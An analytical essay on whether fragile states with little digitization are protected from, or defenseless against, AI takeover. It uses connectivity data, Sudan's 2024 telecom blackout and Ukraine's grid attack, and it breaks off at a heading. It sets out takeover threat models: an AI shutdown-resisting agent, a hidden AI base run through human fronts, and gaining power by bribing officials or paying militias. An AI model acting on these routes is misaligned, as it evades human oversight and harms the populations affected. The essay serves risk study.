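# Whether low digitization protects fragile states from AI takeover or leaves them defenseless

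## What are the two claims about low digitization and AI takeover?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system gains power over a country or the whole world that people can no longer take back. Descriptions of how this might happen usually include the AI hacking into government networks, banks, factories and weapons and using them for its own ends. But some countries have few computers to hack. Where a state has collapsed or been wrecked by a long war, clerks may keep records on paper, traders may deal in cash, and the phone network may reach only the larger towns.

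The protection claim is that a fragile state with low digitization might be hard to take over, since it has little that an AI could seize by hacking. The defenselessness claim is that such a state might be helpless, since nobody there could notice or remove an AI that had gained a position by other means. Both claims could be true of the same country, because how much an AI could seize by hacking is separate from how well the country could detect and remove one.

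### Fragile states

A fragile state is a country whose government has little capacity to control territory, provide services or absorb shocks. Collapse is the extreme case. Experts disagree on a more precise definition. *State Fragility*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues (2025), cites more than 35 frameworks for assessing fragility and counts about 65 countries that the World Bank, the IMF or the OECD considers fragile. The lists agree well on the worst cases and less well on the rest.

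The OECD, an organization of 38 mostly wealthy countries, publishes one of the standard lists of fragile states. Its *States of Fragility 2025* (2025) defines fragility as exposure to risk combined with too little resilience to manage, absorb or mitigate it, and measures it with 56 indicators, from economics to security. One chapter, *The state of fragility in 2025* (2025), classifies 43 of 177 countries and territories as having high fragility and another 18 as having extreme fragility. These 61 places are home to 2.1 billion people, a quarter of the world's population, and to 72% of the world's extreme poor. Twenty-four of them are in armed conflict, and the OECD describes eight as in a state of war.

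More of the 61 fragile states are middle-income (34) than low-income (26), and a middle-income country can have many computers.

Cebotari and colleagues prefer to identify fragility by how a system responds to stress. In a fragile system, a shock twice as large does more than twice the harm. They tested this idea on recessions, conflicts and coups, not on AI. If it also applies to AI, an intrusion that a sturdier state would absorb could do disproportionate damage in a fragile one.

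### Digitization, misaligned AI and footholds

Digitization is the degree to which a country's administration, money, infrastructure and communication run on networked computers. Exposure is how many systems an attacker can reach and how much depends on them. The two usually rise together, but not always. A country can have low digitization and still be seriously exposed if every salary passes through a single, badly guarded payment network.

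A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. In misuse, by contrast, the AI does what a criminal or a dictator asks of it. Misalignment does not require malice. For example, an AI agent assigned to keep a business running could treat a shutdown as another obstacle and act to prevent it.

An AI needs levers to change events in a country, such as a hacked system, a payment or a persuaded official. Some levers work only once. A foothold is a lasting position in computers, money, organizations or territory from which an AI can act and expand. Examples include hidden access to a ministry's server, a front company with a bank account, or a building full of computers guarded by a militia. A foothold is not a takeover as long as people can still end it.

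How permanent a takeover has to be depends partly on the definition. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the wording of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Takeover corresponds to the "impossible" case. But the point at which recovery becomes impossible probably varies by country. A recovery that would take a rich state one bad year may be impossible for a government that cannot pay its soldiers.

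### The protection claim

The protection claim needs four premises:

1. Fragile states run few networked systems, and little that their people depend on runs through those systems.
2. Where there is little to hack, an AI loses levers that it would need to gain power over the country.
3. Other levers, such as payments, hired helpers and persuaded officials, do not make up for the loss.
4. The country stays this way for as long as AI takeover remains a danger.

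If all four premises hold, a fragile state with low digitization is harder for an AI to take over than a digitized one. The conclusion depends most on the premise about other levers. Someone can accept that hacking would achieve nothing in a country without computers and still reject the conclusion, because warlords took power long before computers existed.

The premise about time is easy to overlook. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda et al., 2024) gives the example of Myanmar, where under one percent of the population had internet access in 2011 and roughly 44 percent had it by 2020. By the OECD's measure, Myanmar is also among the countries where fragility has increased most since 2015. A country's population can therefore get online quickly without its state getting any stronger. Myanmar's exposure may not have risen as fast as its internet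 access, because the access figures don't measure how far the government moved its records and payments onto networks.

The protection claim is an attractive intuition, but people rarely argue for it at length, and it has no literature comparable to that on AI takeover in general.

### The defenselessness claim

Here the starting point is an AI that already has a foothold, or could get one:

1. An AI can gain a foothold in a fragile state, by hacking or by some other means.
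2. The state lacks the means to notice the foothold while it is still small.
3. Even after noticing it, the state cannot remove it, because it does not control the territory, the servers or the money involved.
4. No foreign government, company or aid organization does the job in its place.

On this view, the state lacks coping capacity, meaning the people, institutions and tools a society uses to notice, contain and recover from an attack. One example is a computer emergency response team (CERT), which detects and handles attacks for a country or an organization. Another is manual fallback, the ability to keep a service running by hand or on paper when its computers fail. Manual fallback complicates the claim, because a poor country may have more of it than a rich one.

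This claim has more written support, though most of it addresses related questions. Abungu and colleagues argue that advanced AI will do disproportionate harm in countries of the Global South with weak state institutions and recurring armed conflict. They list six dangers, including worse wars, lasting authoritarian rule and manipulation on a new scale. The sixth is misalignment, but they attribute it to developers having no foolproof way to make advanced models act on good values, which would endanger stable states as much as fragile ones. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, come closest to claiming that low digitization leaves fragile states defenseless, and they call this part of their work speculative.

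A broader argument is that many poor countries have little capacity to adapt to the misuse of AI. Much AI policy relies on the hope that societies will adapt to harmful systems that slip past regulation. This requires people to monitor how AI is used across the country, engineers who can protect hospitals and power grids, and officials with enough standing to reach AI companies. Donors cannot supply most of this capacity, because it consists of trust, personal networks and working institutions. A government can copy a security procedure, as airports did after the attacks of September 11, 2001, or buy a finished product and depend on the seller from then on. Neither gives it the engineers it needs to restart a grid after a cyberattack.

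The same argument has to allow for an exception that resembles the protection claim. In some places, so few people have technical skills that misuse of AI might fall to almost nothing, even though a cyberattack from outside would do great damage there. This exception supports the protection claim less than it seems to, because misuse stays low there for lack of local people who could use a model to do harm. A misaligned AI has the technical skills itself, so it does not need local people for them.

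### Why both claims can be true

A simple product keeps the two apart:

chance of takeover = chance that an AI gains a foothold × chance that the foothold then grows past removal

Low exposure reduces the chance that an AI gains a foothold in a country, while weak coping capacity raises the chance that a foothold grows past removal. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an AI has a 20% chance of gaining a foothold in a digitized country, and a foothold there has a 10% chance of growing past removal. The chance of takeover is then 2%. If the corresponding figures for a fragile state are 5% and 60%, its chance of takeover is 3%. Both claims hold in this example, since the fragile state is less likely to face a foothold and less able to remove one, but its overall risk is higher. If the 60% were 30%, its chance of takeover would be 1.5%, making it the safer of the two. Abstract reasoning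 about the claims can't settle which case is closer to reality.

The factors are also not independent. The networks that give an attacker a way in also carry the logs, phone calls and bank alerts people use to find out that something is wrong. Removing those networks lowers the first factor and may raise the second.

The defenselessness claim is often confused with the weak-target assumption, a separate belief that war and institutional damage make attacks on a country more likely to succeed in the first place. Ukraine is a reason to doubt this assumption, because the OECD judges that the Ukrainian government's cybersecurity has grown stronger.

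Researchers who measure national resilience already treat the two quantities separately. The OECD tracks "exposure to risk" and "coping capacities" in its work on fragility, although its exposure takes in droughts and debt as well as computers. For AI, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose sorting indicators about a country into three categories:

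- Vulnerability covers the background conditions that predispose a society to harm. For cyber risks, they suggest measuring national reliance on digital services and the number and severity of attacks. For all risks, they add poverty, weak state capacity and lack of peace.
- Coping capacity covers the resources for responding and recovering right after a shock: the tracking and handling of incidents, the supply of security professionals, the speed at which organizations install software fixes.
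- Adaptive capacity covers policies that change the picture over years, such as training programs and security standards for critical infrastructure.

A fragile state with low digitization does well on reliance on digital services, which is consistent with the protection claim, but does badly on nearly everything else, including the other indicators of vulnerability.

Gandhi and colleagues admit that vulnerability and coping capacity may overlap. They considered separating the two cleanly by defining vulnerability as the harm that would follow if society made no meaningful response, but decided that this would be too hard to measure. A clinic that keeps paper files, for example, relies less on computers, which lowers its vulnerability, and it can also carry on during an outage, which looks like coping capacity. Counting the paper files under both headings makes low digitization look more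 protective than it is.

The framework cannot yet be applied to takeover. Gandhi and colleagues developed it for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological attacks. They considered a category for loss of control over AI but left it out because the definitions were not ready. In their only trial, on Australia, they did not attempt an overall score and found no cybersecurity index detailed enough to use. Data on fragile states is unlikely to be better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists a gap in the evidence on how much AI risks vary between world regions, especially Asia, Africa and Latin America, where digitization is moving fast.

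### Three events that are easy to confuse

The protection claim is about an AI taking over a fragile state, which means gaining lasting power over that country, whatever happens elsewhere. An AI's motive for doing this is not obvious, since a collapsed state has little industry and even less computing power, though it may have minerals, armed men and a seat at the United Nations.

Using a fragile state as a base requires much less. Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* describes how AIs working against humanity might set up an "AI headquarters" where they could safely run servers and factories. They might recruit people to rent the property for them, or strike a deal with some government. The site would belong to humans on paper, so the authorities would have trouble recognizing it, and in time it might become dangerous enough that other countries would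 hesitate to attack it. The host government could stay in office and even profit. Karnofsky's argument is general, but such a site would be especially hard to detect where nobody keeps a reliable register of land or companies. However, low digitization would also make a state less suitable as a base, because servers need steady electricity and fast connections.

In a worldwide takeover, an AI wins power mainly in the countries that have the computers, factories and armies, and the fragile state comes under its control as a result. Karnofsky estimates that the developer of the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year, using only the computing power that went into training it. Paper records and a good CERT would matter less against an opponent that large, which had already beaten the strongest states, than they do in the other two events. The protection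 claim could therefore be correct about a local takeover but irrelevant to a worldwide one.

People could also seize a country with the help of an AI that obeys them. *AI-enabled coups will happen first in developing countries*, a short forum post, predicts that such power grabs will start in countries that use the most advanced AI without producing it, where the guardrails that protect people in the producing countries do not apply. No misaligned AI is involved, so the prediction supports neither claim directly. But the post also says that countries may come to depend irreversibly on American or Chinese models for their economies and armed forces. This bears on the protection claim because a government with hardly any computers of its own could still give an AI a great deal of authority through a few rented services.

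## How digitized are fragile states, and who runs their systems?

Many fragile states run few networked systems, which is the premise of the claim that low digitization protects them. But in Sudan and Somalia, two of the countries that war has damaged most, people pay for food by phone, and a single failure can leave them unable to buy it.

### Internet use and mobile coverage

The standard figures come from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technologies. ITU (2026) estimates that 32% of people in low-income countries use the internet, against 93% in high-income countries. Among people aged ten and over in low-income countries, 57% own a mobile phone. The latest estimates for individual countries vary widely:

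| Country | Share of people using the internet | Year of estimate |
|---|---|---|
| South Sudan | 7% | 2019 |
| Chad | 13% | 2024 |
| Central African Republic | 14% | 2024 |
| Afghanistan | 16% | 2024 |
| Yemen | 18% | 2019 |
| Sudan | 19% | 2017 |
| Somalia | 28% | 2024 |
| Haiti | 48% | 2024 |
| Ukraine | 83% | 2024 |
| Canada | 94% | 2024 |

Not every war-damaged country belongs near the top of this table. Iraq and Libya, where governments share territory with militias, are both at about 82%, close to Ukraine's figure.

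The older estimates deserve little trust. Sudan's dates from 2017, six years before its current war began, and Reuters' *Sudanese left in the dark by RSF-imposed telecoms blackout* (2024) reports that people there had come to use smartphones for most aspects of life. For South Sudan, the Internet Society's *South Sudan* profile gives 12% instead of 7%, while BuddeComm's *South Sudan Telecoms Market Report* puts about 85% of the population offline, which implies that about 15% are online. ITU's *Measuring digital development* (2026), an index of 159 economies, has no entry for Chad, the Central African Republic or Haiti. To be included, a country needs recent official data on at least five of the ten indicators, which a government with little capacity may be unable to supply.

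Mobile networks reach many more people than use them. In Afghanistan, 67% of the population lived within range of a 3G signal in 2023 and 34% within range of the faster 4G, but only 16% were online a year later. In South Sudan, 4G reaches 62% of people. Across Africa, 63% of people live within range of mobile broadband but do not use it, according to a 2026 study by the mobile industry's trade body, reported in News Central's *Just 9% of Africans Lack Internet Coverage*.

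Price explains part of this gap. A package of calls and data for a heavy user costs 16% of average income in Afghanistan and 23% in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, compared with 0.6% in the typical high-income country. The gap matters for the claim that low digitization protects fragile states, because low internet use can coexist with a fairly extensive network. An attacker could try to seize the existing masts, switching centers and billing computers even if most people nearby can't afford to go online.

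### What the user figures leave out

ITU counts people as internet users if they have been online in the past three months. That count is a poor measure of exposure because it leaves out the computers that organizations run.

Low-income countries have very few fixed lines, and ITU notes that the subscribers are mostly businesses and institutions that use them heavily. So these lines probably belong to the organizations an attacker would most like to reach, such as banks, ministries and aid agencies.

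Access is uneven within countries too. About 80% of South Sudan's people live outside the main towns, where the mobile operators' trade body describes connectivity as very limited (GSMA, 2024). But the country's displaced people make considerable use of phones wherever a network exists, so a family in a camp may be better connected than a government office in the next county.

In Somalia, phone companies have taken over part of the state's role in providing money. The central government and central bank collapsed in 1991, forgers went on printing shillings, and people lost faith in the notes. Telecom companies later began offering mobile money, which lets customers hold a balance in US dollars with the phone company and send it by text menu. By 2017, roughly seven in ten Somalis over the age of 16 were using it. The service works on the cheapest handsets and uses the phone network's signaling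 channel instead of the internet, so many of its users count as offline. Somalia's 28% figure is therefore a poor measure of how much its economy depends on computers. The companies keep the balances on their own servers, and in most of the south one company, Hormuud, dominates the market.

War can also push people toward digital payment. Reuters found that commerce in Sudan came to rely largely on e-wallets (payment apps) as incomes dried up, thieves took people's belongings and banks struggled. A looter can take banknotes from a house more easily than a balance from an app. This runs against the intuition that a collapsing country falls back on cash and paper, which underlies the claim that low digitization protects fragile states.

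### Biometric registers

Aid agencies and foreign armies have built some of the most detailed databases in fragile states. Agencies use biometric registers, which identify people by fingerprints, irises or faces, to stop anyone from collecting rations twice. These registers are especially useful where few people have identity papers. As a result, an agency may have an iris scan of a refugee who has never opened a bank account.

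Afghanistan shows what can happen to such data when the state falls. US forces had spent years scanning Afghans with handheld devices, and foreign donors had paid for government databases, including a payroll system with about half a million records on soldiers and police. When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, they captured some of the scanners and inherited the government's systems. It remains unclear how much they could read from the scanners, but the payroll data was dangerous regardless because it identified people who had fought the Taliban.

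Afghanistan's digitization was low by any national average, but its government had built a searchable list of its security forces. The case shows that a register can outlast the government that was supposed to protect it, and that nobody may then have the authority or access to delete it. It doesn't show how easily an AI could have broken in from outside, because the danger came from people who seized offices and equipment.

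### Why a few systems can matter so much

A rich country gives an attacker many more targets, but it also has more ways to work around each failure. If one bank's app stops working, customers can use a card from another bank, withdraw cash or borrow from a neighbor whose bank still works. Where nearly everyone uses the same service, these alternatives all fail at the same time.

Internet access in a fragile state can depend on a single cable. In 2017 a ship damaged the undersea cable serving southern Somalia, and much of the area lost its internet connection for about three weeks. South Sudan is landlocked, and BuddeComm believes its internet growth depends partly on access to international fiber cables and on completing a national backbone, the main lines that connect local networks. The Internet Society gives South Sudan's internet a resilience score of 23%, which means it has little capacity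 to withstand faults.

Concentration weakens the claim that low digitization protects fragile states, but doesn't refute it. An attacker still has fewer places to start, and one well-guarded operator could be harder to break into than a hundred careless ones. But an attacker who gets into a single system may gain leverage over most of the country.

### Sudan's blackout of February 2024

The clearest example is a blackout in Sudan that began ten months into the war between the army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group. Three companies provided nearly all mobile service. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2024) identifies them as Sudani, which is local; MTN, which is South African; and Zain Sudan, which belongs to a Kuwaiti group.

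Internet traffic measurements show that MTN and Sudani went offline on the afternoon of February 2, Global Voices reported. Zain followed on February 7. Industry sources told Reuters that the blackout began later, on February 5, but agreed that it became complete on February 7. Large parts of Darfur, in the west, had already been without service for months.

Most accounts blame the RSF, which controlled most of the capital, Khartoum, including the companies' headquarters and central equipment. According to Reuters' sources, RSF soldiers had threatened to cut off the country unless engineers restored service in Darfur. An industry official said that lack of fuel and dangerous working conditions were keeping Darfur offline. The RSF denied responsibility, but Zain's managing director told the Sudanese news outlet Dabanga that the RSF had cut the company's service (*Communications blackout continues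 in large parts of Sudan*). Amnesty International's *Sudan* (2024) reports that both sides had used such shutdowns earlier in the war.

Soldiers controlled the buildings that housed the switching equipment, and industry sources in The EastAfrican's *RSF brings down telecoms networks across Sudan, sources say* said the soldiers could turn the networks off without permanent damage. Global Voices also reported sabotage of Zain's equipment. A government spokesperson promised to reroute the network through the sea to prevent a repeat. But a telecom specialist pointed out in Dabanga's *Sudan total communications blackout continues* that undersea cables link Sudan to other countries and do not carry its domestic calls. Another cable would not have removed the weak point in Khartoum.

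The effects spread far beyond phone calls:

- The civil registry stopped work completely, including the issuing of passports.
- The banking system was paralyzed. The payment apps Bankak and Fawry were still running, but most people had no network through which to reach them.
- Families lost the money that relatives abroad normally sent by phone. A Sudanese doctor living abroad told Reuters that his family depended on his transfers and that he could not contact them.
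- Volunteer kitchens could not pay for supplies. One volunteer said that no trader would hand over food for free and that people would begin to starve. Another said that kitchens in Bahri, across the river from central Khartoum, had been about to restock and held no more than ten days of food.
- Aid agencies struggled to pay suppliers and could not support staff if something went wrong at a distribution site.

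Landlines from Sudani and a smaller company, Canar, kept working, and crowds gathered outside Canar's building in Port Sudan hoping for a connection. People in Darfur used Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, with the city of Nyala as the hub. Terminals had spread despite a government order against them, but most Sudanese had no access to one.

Sudani's network returned in army-held areas of the north and east after about two weeks. Zain and MTN were still down a week later, and the outages had caused a severe shortage of cash.

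Manual fallback was weak in Sudan, where it should have been strong if low digitization protects fragile states. Kitchens there had cooks, volunteers and traders willing to sell, but no way to pay. People had stopped keeping enough cash to replace the payment apps, partly because the war had made cash unsafe.

The blackout is weaker evidence about hacking, because the RSF did not need to defeat anyone's computer security. A remote intruder might have failed where armed men succeeded. The blackout does show how much depended on three networks, which counts of internet users don't measure. An AI that gained control of such networks might prefer to keep them running so that it could read messages or redirect payments.

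### Who hosts and maintains the systems

Foreign groups owned two of Sudan's three network operators, MTN and Zain. This did not protect their networks; the central equipment was in Khartoum, and both companies said the outages were beyond their control.

A Starlink user in Nyala holds the terminal, but SpaceX runs the satellites and decides which accounts may connect. The Sudanese government could ban the terminals but could not keep them out, and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) could not shut down the service by occupying an office in Khartoum. Starlink therefore removes one local point of failure but makes its users dependent on a single US company.

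Palestinian networks are subject to another kind of outside control, because Israel controls the radio frequencies their operators need. About 87% of Palestinians were online in 2023, a higher share than in Ukraine, yet the ITU lists no 4G coverage for 2024.

Aid registers are often kept abroad as well. The UN refugee agency stores biometric records from many countries in a central database in Geneva. Local authorities sometimes resist outside control of this kind of data. In 2019 the World Food Programme partly suspended food aid in Sanaa, the Yemeni capital, in a dispute with the Houthi authorities over diverted food and the biometric registration meant to prevent it, which the Houthis opposed because an outside agency would control the data.

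Foreign hosting has mixed implications for the two claims about AI takeover. It can strengthen a fragile state's defenses because a large vendor can afford security staff that a bankrupt ministry cannot, and its servers keep running if the capital falls. This counts against the defenselessness claim, which assumes that no outsider does the state's job. But a vendor protects its own service and has no duty to protect the rest of the country. A government may also be unable to inspect a foreign system or switch it off.

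Foreign hosting more directly weakens the claim that low digitization protects fragile states, since an AI could gain influence in one without breaking into any computer there. It would instead need access to the vendor, aid agency or satellite company that runs the state's systems. Such organizations can be breached. In a 2022 attack on servers in Switzerland, intruders accessed Red Cross data on more than half a million people, many of them separated from their families by war or disaster. A count of the computers in a country leaves out the foreign-hosted systems it depends on.

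### How fast the picture is changing

ITU's *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025) put internet use in low-income countries at 23%. A year later the figure was 32%. The difference is probably not one year's growth, because ITU revises its past estimates with each edition and the World Bank changes its list of low-income countries. For the least developed countries, a larger group that the UN defines, ITU (2025) reported 34% online and annual growth of 7.4%, a rate that would double internet use in about ten years.

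Mobile networks are spreading faster than internet use. In the average low-income country in ITU's index, 4G coverage rose from 43% of the population in 2021 to 62% in 2024, while the share of people online stayed at about 22%. These averages count each country equally regardless of population, and they exclude several of the most fragile states, so they are only a rough guide to where the worst-off countries are heading.

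Mobile subscriptions can keep growing during a political crisis. MTN's mobile subscribers in South Sudan increased by 24.8% in the year to March 2025. But war can reverse this growth, and people in Darfur went months without service.

The claim that low digitization protects fragile states depends on digitization staying low, and the main barrier to going online is becoming easier to remove. About half of Africa's population lived beyond the reach of mobile broadband in 2014, but only 9% do now. In low-income countries, the average price of a heavy user's phone package fell from 21% of income to 14% between the 2023 and 2026 editions of the index. If prices keep falling, many Africans who have coverage but don't use it could come online without new masts.

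## What does a lack of digital systems deny an attacker?

Networked systems let an attacker work from a distance, watch people, move money, operate machinery and repeat one attack on thousands of targets. Where digitization stays low, most of this takes people, vehicles and time, and some of it becomes impossible.

### Remote access, surveillance and payments

An AI is software, so it can act directly only on equipment it can reach through a connection. To change an entry in a paper land register, it would have to find someone with physical access to the book and pay or deceive them. Altering the registers of a hundred districts might take a hundred such people, any of whom could talk. If the districts kept their records on one server, a single stolen password might be enough.

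Surveillance without computers takes an enormous staff. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, worked mostly from paper files. By 1989 it had about 90,000 employees and around 180,000 informers, or roughly one person in every 60 in the country. A phone company's records already show who called whom and roughly where each phone was. An intruder who copied them could identify an army's officers and their families without recruiting informers. Countries with low internet use can still hold digital records that identify soldiers, as Afghanistan did in its payroll of soldiers and police.

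Money is also easier to steal or hand out through a network. In February 2016, hackers who had broken into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank sent orders for nearly $1 billion to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which held some of the central bank's dollars. Most of the orders failed, but $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines. Stealing that sum in hundred-dollar bills would have meant carrying about 800 kilograms of paper past guards. The hackers still needed accomplices in Manila to withdraw the money and launder it through casinos. An AI that wanted to pay a militia in a cash economy would also need people to hand out the notes. Where people hold their money on their phones, as in Somalia, it could mostly do without that help.

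### The 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid

The best evidence for operating machinery by hand comes from the best-documented case of an attacker controlling machinery over a network. Three regional power companies in Ukraine had automated their substations so dispatchers could open and close circuit breakers, the large switches that connect and disconnect power lines, from a control room. On the afternoon of December 23, 2015, intruders used these controls to cut power to about 225,000 customers.

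The fullest public account is *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's center for sharing security information, and SANS, a US training institute. The intruders had been inside the companies' networks for more than six months before the attack. They had emailed office staff Word and Excel files, which installed malware when someone opened one and allowed its embedded program to run. They seem to have used the malware to record keystrokes and collect passwords, although ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), a US government alert, says only that they obtained legitimate credentials by unknown means. They then moved from the office network to the grid control network through a remote connection that apparently required only a password. Finally, they took over the dispatchers'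 workstations, locked the dispatchers out and opened the breakers.

Every step of the attack depended on a connection that the companies had set up for their own use. E-ISAC and SANS think automation made these companies attractive targets, but they also say that why the attackers chose them is an open question. They counted at least 27 affected substations and suspected the true number was higher, since one company had reported losing 30. On a grid with only hand-operated switches, the same blackout would have required saboteurs at dozens of sites within the same half hour.

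The intruders also tried to keep the power off. They overwrote the software in the devices that carried commands to the substations, so that nobody could close the breakers from a control room. They wiped computers and flooded a call center with thousands of calls. They reprogrammed the backup power supply of at least one company so that its own buildings would lose electricity too.

None of this stopped crews from driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. Power came back within one to six hours, according to the lecture series OT Security Notes (2026). Insurance Journal (2016) reported that switching to manual operation also shut the intruders out, because it disconnected the infected workstations and servers from the grid. A company that could not run without those machines would have had to either leave the intruders in control or leave its customers without power.

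In *Ten Years After Ukraine’s Power Grid Cyberattack*, Lee and Conway, who helped investigate the attack, attribute the quick recovery largely to operators who still knew how to run the grid manually, and warn against mistaking it for a success of cyber defense. The companies had to do without their automation for almost a year, so manual operation kept the blackout short but did little to limit the damage to their equipment. The blackout was also small by national standards, and E-ISAC and SANS rate its effect on Ukraine's power system as low.

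### The 2025 attack on Ukraine's railway

On March 23, 2025, a cyberattack took down the online services of Ukraine's state railway, Ukrzaliznytsia, including ticket sales. Civilian flights had stopped when Russia invaded in 2022, so the railway was the country's main long-distance carrier. The trains kept running, but long queues formed at stations. The company put more staff in its ticket offices, and soldiers could buy tickets from conductors on board. Online sales resumed about four days later.

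The company had prepared backup procedures after earlier attacks, and these clearly helped it sell tickets. Whether they also kept the trains moving is less clear. The visible damage was to ticketing and other customer services, so the attackers may never have reached the systems that direct the trains. The power grid is the stronger case, because the intruders there had full control of the machinery and crews took it back by hand.

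### One attack on many targets

Software is easy to copy, and so are attacks on it. Lee and Conway say that the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid took 20 people 45 minutes. In December 2016 the attackers struck the grid again with malware that could do the same work in 45 seconds and be reused against any transmission substation in the world with the same equipment. Lee runs a company that sells protection for industrial systems, so he has an interest in stressing such threats, but the change from manual to automated attacks is not in dispute.

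Differences between control systems used to make it hard to reuse an attack. The three power companies attacked in 2015 used three different control programs, and the intruders had to learn each one. Lee and Conway argue that such differences protected infrastructure for decades and that standard equipment is now eroding them. AI also weakens this defense by reducing the labor of studying unfamiliar systems, so a poor country's mix of old and donated machines may protect it less than it once would have. Having no connection is a more durable obstacle, because even a highly skilled attacker cannot remotely turn a switch that works only by hand.

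In October 2026, a flaw in PHP showed how far one attack can now spread. PHP is a programming language that runs roughly three-quarters of the websites whose language can be identified. Under certain conditions, the flaw let an attacker run programs on a web server without logging in. It had gone unnoticed for more than a decade until two security companies, Calif and Wiz, found it with the help of AI. According to AsiaOne's *Government websites go dark after AI-discovered flaw sparks security scramble* (2026), Wiz said that exploiting it would have been extraordinarily complicated for a human hacker.

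Keeping records on paper denies attackers the ability to make millions of break-in attempts in a day. When PHP's developers published a fix for a security flaw on October 21, attackers could also use it to find the flaw, since AI tools can work backward from a fix with little effort. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, saw thousands of attempts to exploit the flaw in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands in the two hours after it, and millions by the next day.

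### Britain's shutdowns in late 2026

The UK government responded to the PHP security flaw by taking services offline. On October 22, technology minister Baroness Lloyd told the House of Lords that 32 government services were unavailable and four partly unavailable. Ingham (2026), in *Minister says 32 government services offline over PHP security flaw*, quotes her as saying that this was largely a precaution while officials installed updates. France's interior ministry also put all its websites into maintenance, and Finland's state IT provider took public services offline, according to Xinhua's *32 British gov't services offline amid PHP security threat* (2026). The Dutch cybersecurity agency took itself offline too.

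These shutdowns show how exposed a rich state is, but they are poor evidence of harm. The prime minister's office said that no large critical service for the public was affected and that being offline did not mean a service had been hacked. It declined to list the services. The websites of the Office for Budget Responsibility, which checks the government's finances, and of two local councils were back online by early afternoon on October 22.

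The UK also had a warning because OpenAI, whose model Calif had used, briefed the country's National Cyber Security Centre the week before the announcement. The government began fixing its systems early. A government with no such agency might have learned of the flaw from the news, at the same time as attackers did.

A fragile state would have had far fewer websites to take down, which favors the protection claim, but each might have been easier to break into. Of 2.6 million servers that reported their PHP version to the internet-scanning company Censys, about 1.5 million were running a version with no fix, and AsiaOne noted that small sites with little technical help were at higher risk. The number of break-ins is roughly the number of systems multiplied by the chance of breaking into each. In an invented example, a country with a hundredth of Britain's systems, each ten times as easy to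 break into, would suffer a tenth as many break-ins. Low digitization can therefore keep total break-ins lower despite worse security, but the total is a poor measure of the harm if one of the systems broken into is the payment network everyone uses.

On November 27, Britain's welfare department took several online services down after a cyber incident whose nature it did not disclose. The department said that benefits and pensions, which millions of people rely on to pay essential bills, would be paid as normal (Martin, 2026, *British government takes services offline following 'cyber incident'*). As with the October shutdowns, the government could take these services offline because the most important work continued without them.

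In June 2024, a cyberattack on a company that ran laboratory tests for hospitals in south-east London forced two hospital groups to postpone 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to the National Audit Office's *Cyber threat to UK government is severe and advancing quickly*. A hospital that keeps its laboratory results on paper cannot lose them to a cyberattack. In a very poor country, though, such a hospital may never have been able to offer most of those tests.

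### Losing computers and never having had them

Switching to manual control takes preparation. Ukraine's crews could restore power because the breakers had hand controls and because they had done similar work after lightning strikes and equipment failures. They also had vehicles, fuel and safe roads. To recover fully, a company needs spare parts for the devices an attacker has ruined, stored copies of their settings and a backup way to communicate. E-ISAC and SANS recommend all of these, along with agreements to borrow equipment from other companies. A collapsing state tends to lose these resources as its engineers emigrate, spare parts run out and offices burn.

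Countries that never digitized are in a different position, and it varies from service to service:

- People have always run some services by hand, such as a cash market or a court that keeps its records in ledgers. These need no fallback, because the staff practice every day. The protection claim fits them best.
- Other services hardly exist. Fewer than one in ten people in South Sudan have electricity, so an attacker could not black out most of the country. This denies an attacker a lever, but it leaves hospitals and radio stations with less power to work with in any other emergency.
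- Some services arrived in digital form or have replaced their manual version, as payment apps largely had in Sudan before the 2024 blackout.

Ukraine's power companies and railway had plenty of computers, trained staff who could work without them for a while, and a functioning state behind them. The two cases are good evidence for keeping a manual fallback, but neither involves a country with low digitization. They support the claim that low digitization protects fragile states only indirectly, by showing that an attacker who controls the computers does not control equipment that people can still work by hand.

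### Hezbollah's pagers

Avoiding modern technology can also create weaknesses. In February 2024 Hassan Nasrallah, the leader of the Lebanese armed group and political party Hezbollah, told its members to get rid of their mobile phones because Israel could use them to track people. Many carried pagers instead, which receive short radio messages and don't reveal their location. On September 17, 2024, thousands of these pagers exploded across Lebanon and in parts of Syria, and the next day the group's walkie-talkies did too. The explosions killed at least 37 people, including children, and wounded about 3,000.

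Israeli intelligence had hidden explosives in the pagers and sold them to Hezbollah through front companies. The pagers did prevent phone tracking, as intended, but giving up phones left Hezbollah relying on thousands of copies of one unusual device from one supplier. An attacker could exploit that uniformity just as it could exploit a common flaw in software. Even this simple network let Israel detonate the pagers everywhere at once with a radio message. Messengers carrying paper notes would have been slower, but they would not have been vulnerable to a simultaneous attack triggered by one signal.

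The operation also shows how much effort an attack takes when the target avoids computers. It required years of preparation, front companies in several countries and people to build the devices. An AI without human helpers could not have done it, although it might find helpers. A fragile state that bought radios abroad to keep its officials off the phone network would have to open and inspect them to be safe from the same trick. Hezbollah, which is better organized than many governments, failed to find the explosives.

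## How could an AI gain power where there is little to hack?

An AI can gain power without hacking. A government can give it authority, it can persuade people to do what it wants, and it can offer an armed faction money or skills in exchange for help. The claim that low digitization protects fragile states leaves out these methods because it assumes that an AI's power comes mainly from hacking. Persuading a whole population requires that most people be online or at least own a radio, but the other methods can work with one connected office or a single helper with a phone.

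### Authority that a government hands over

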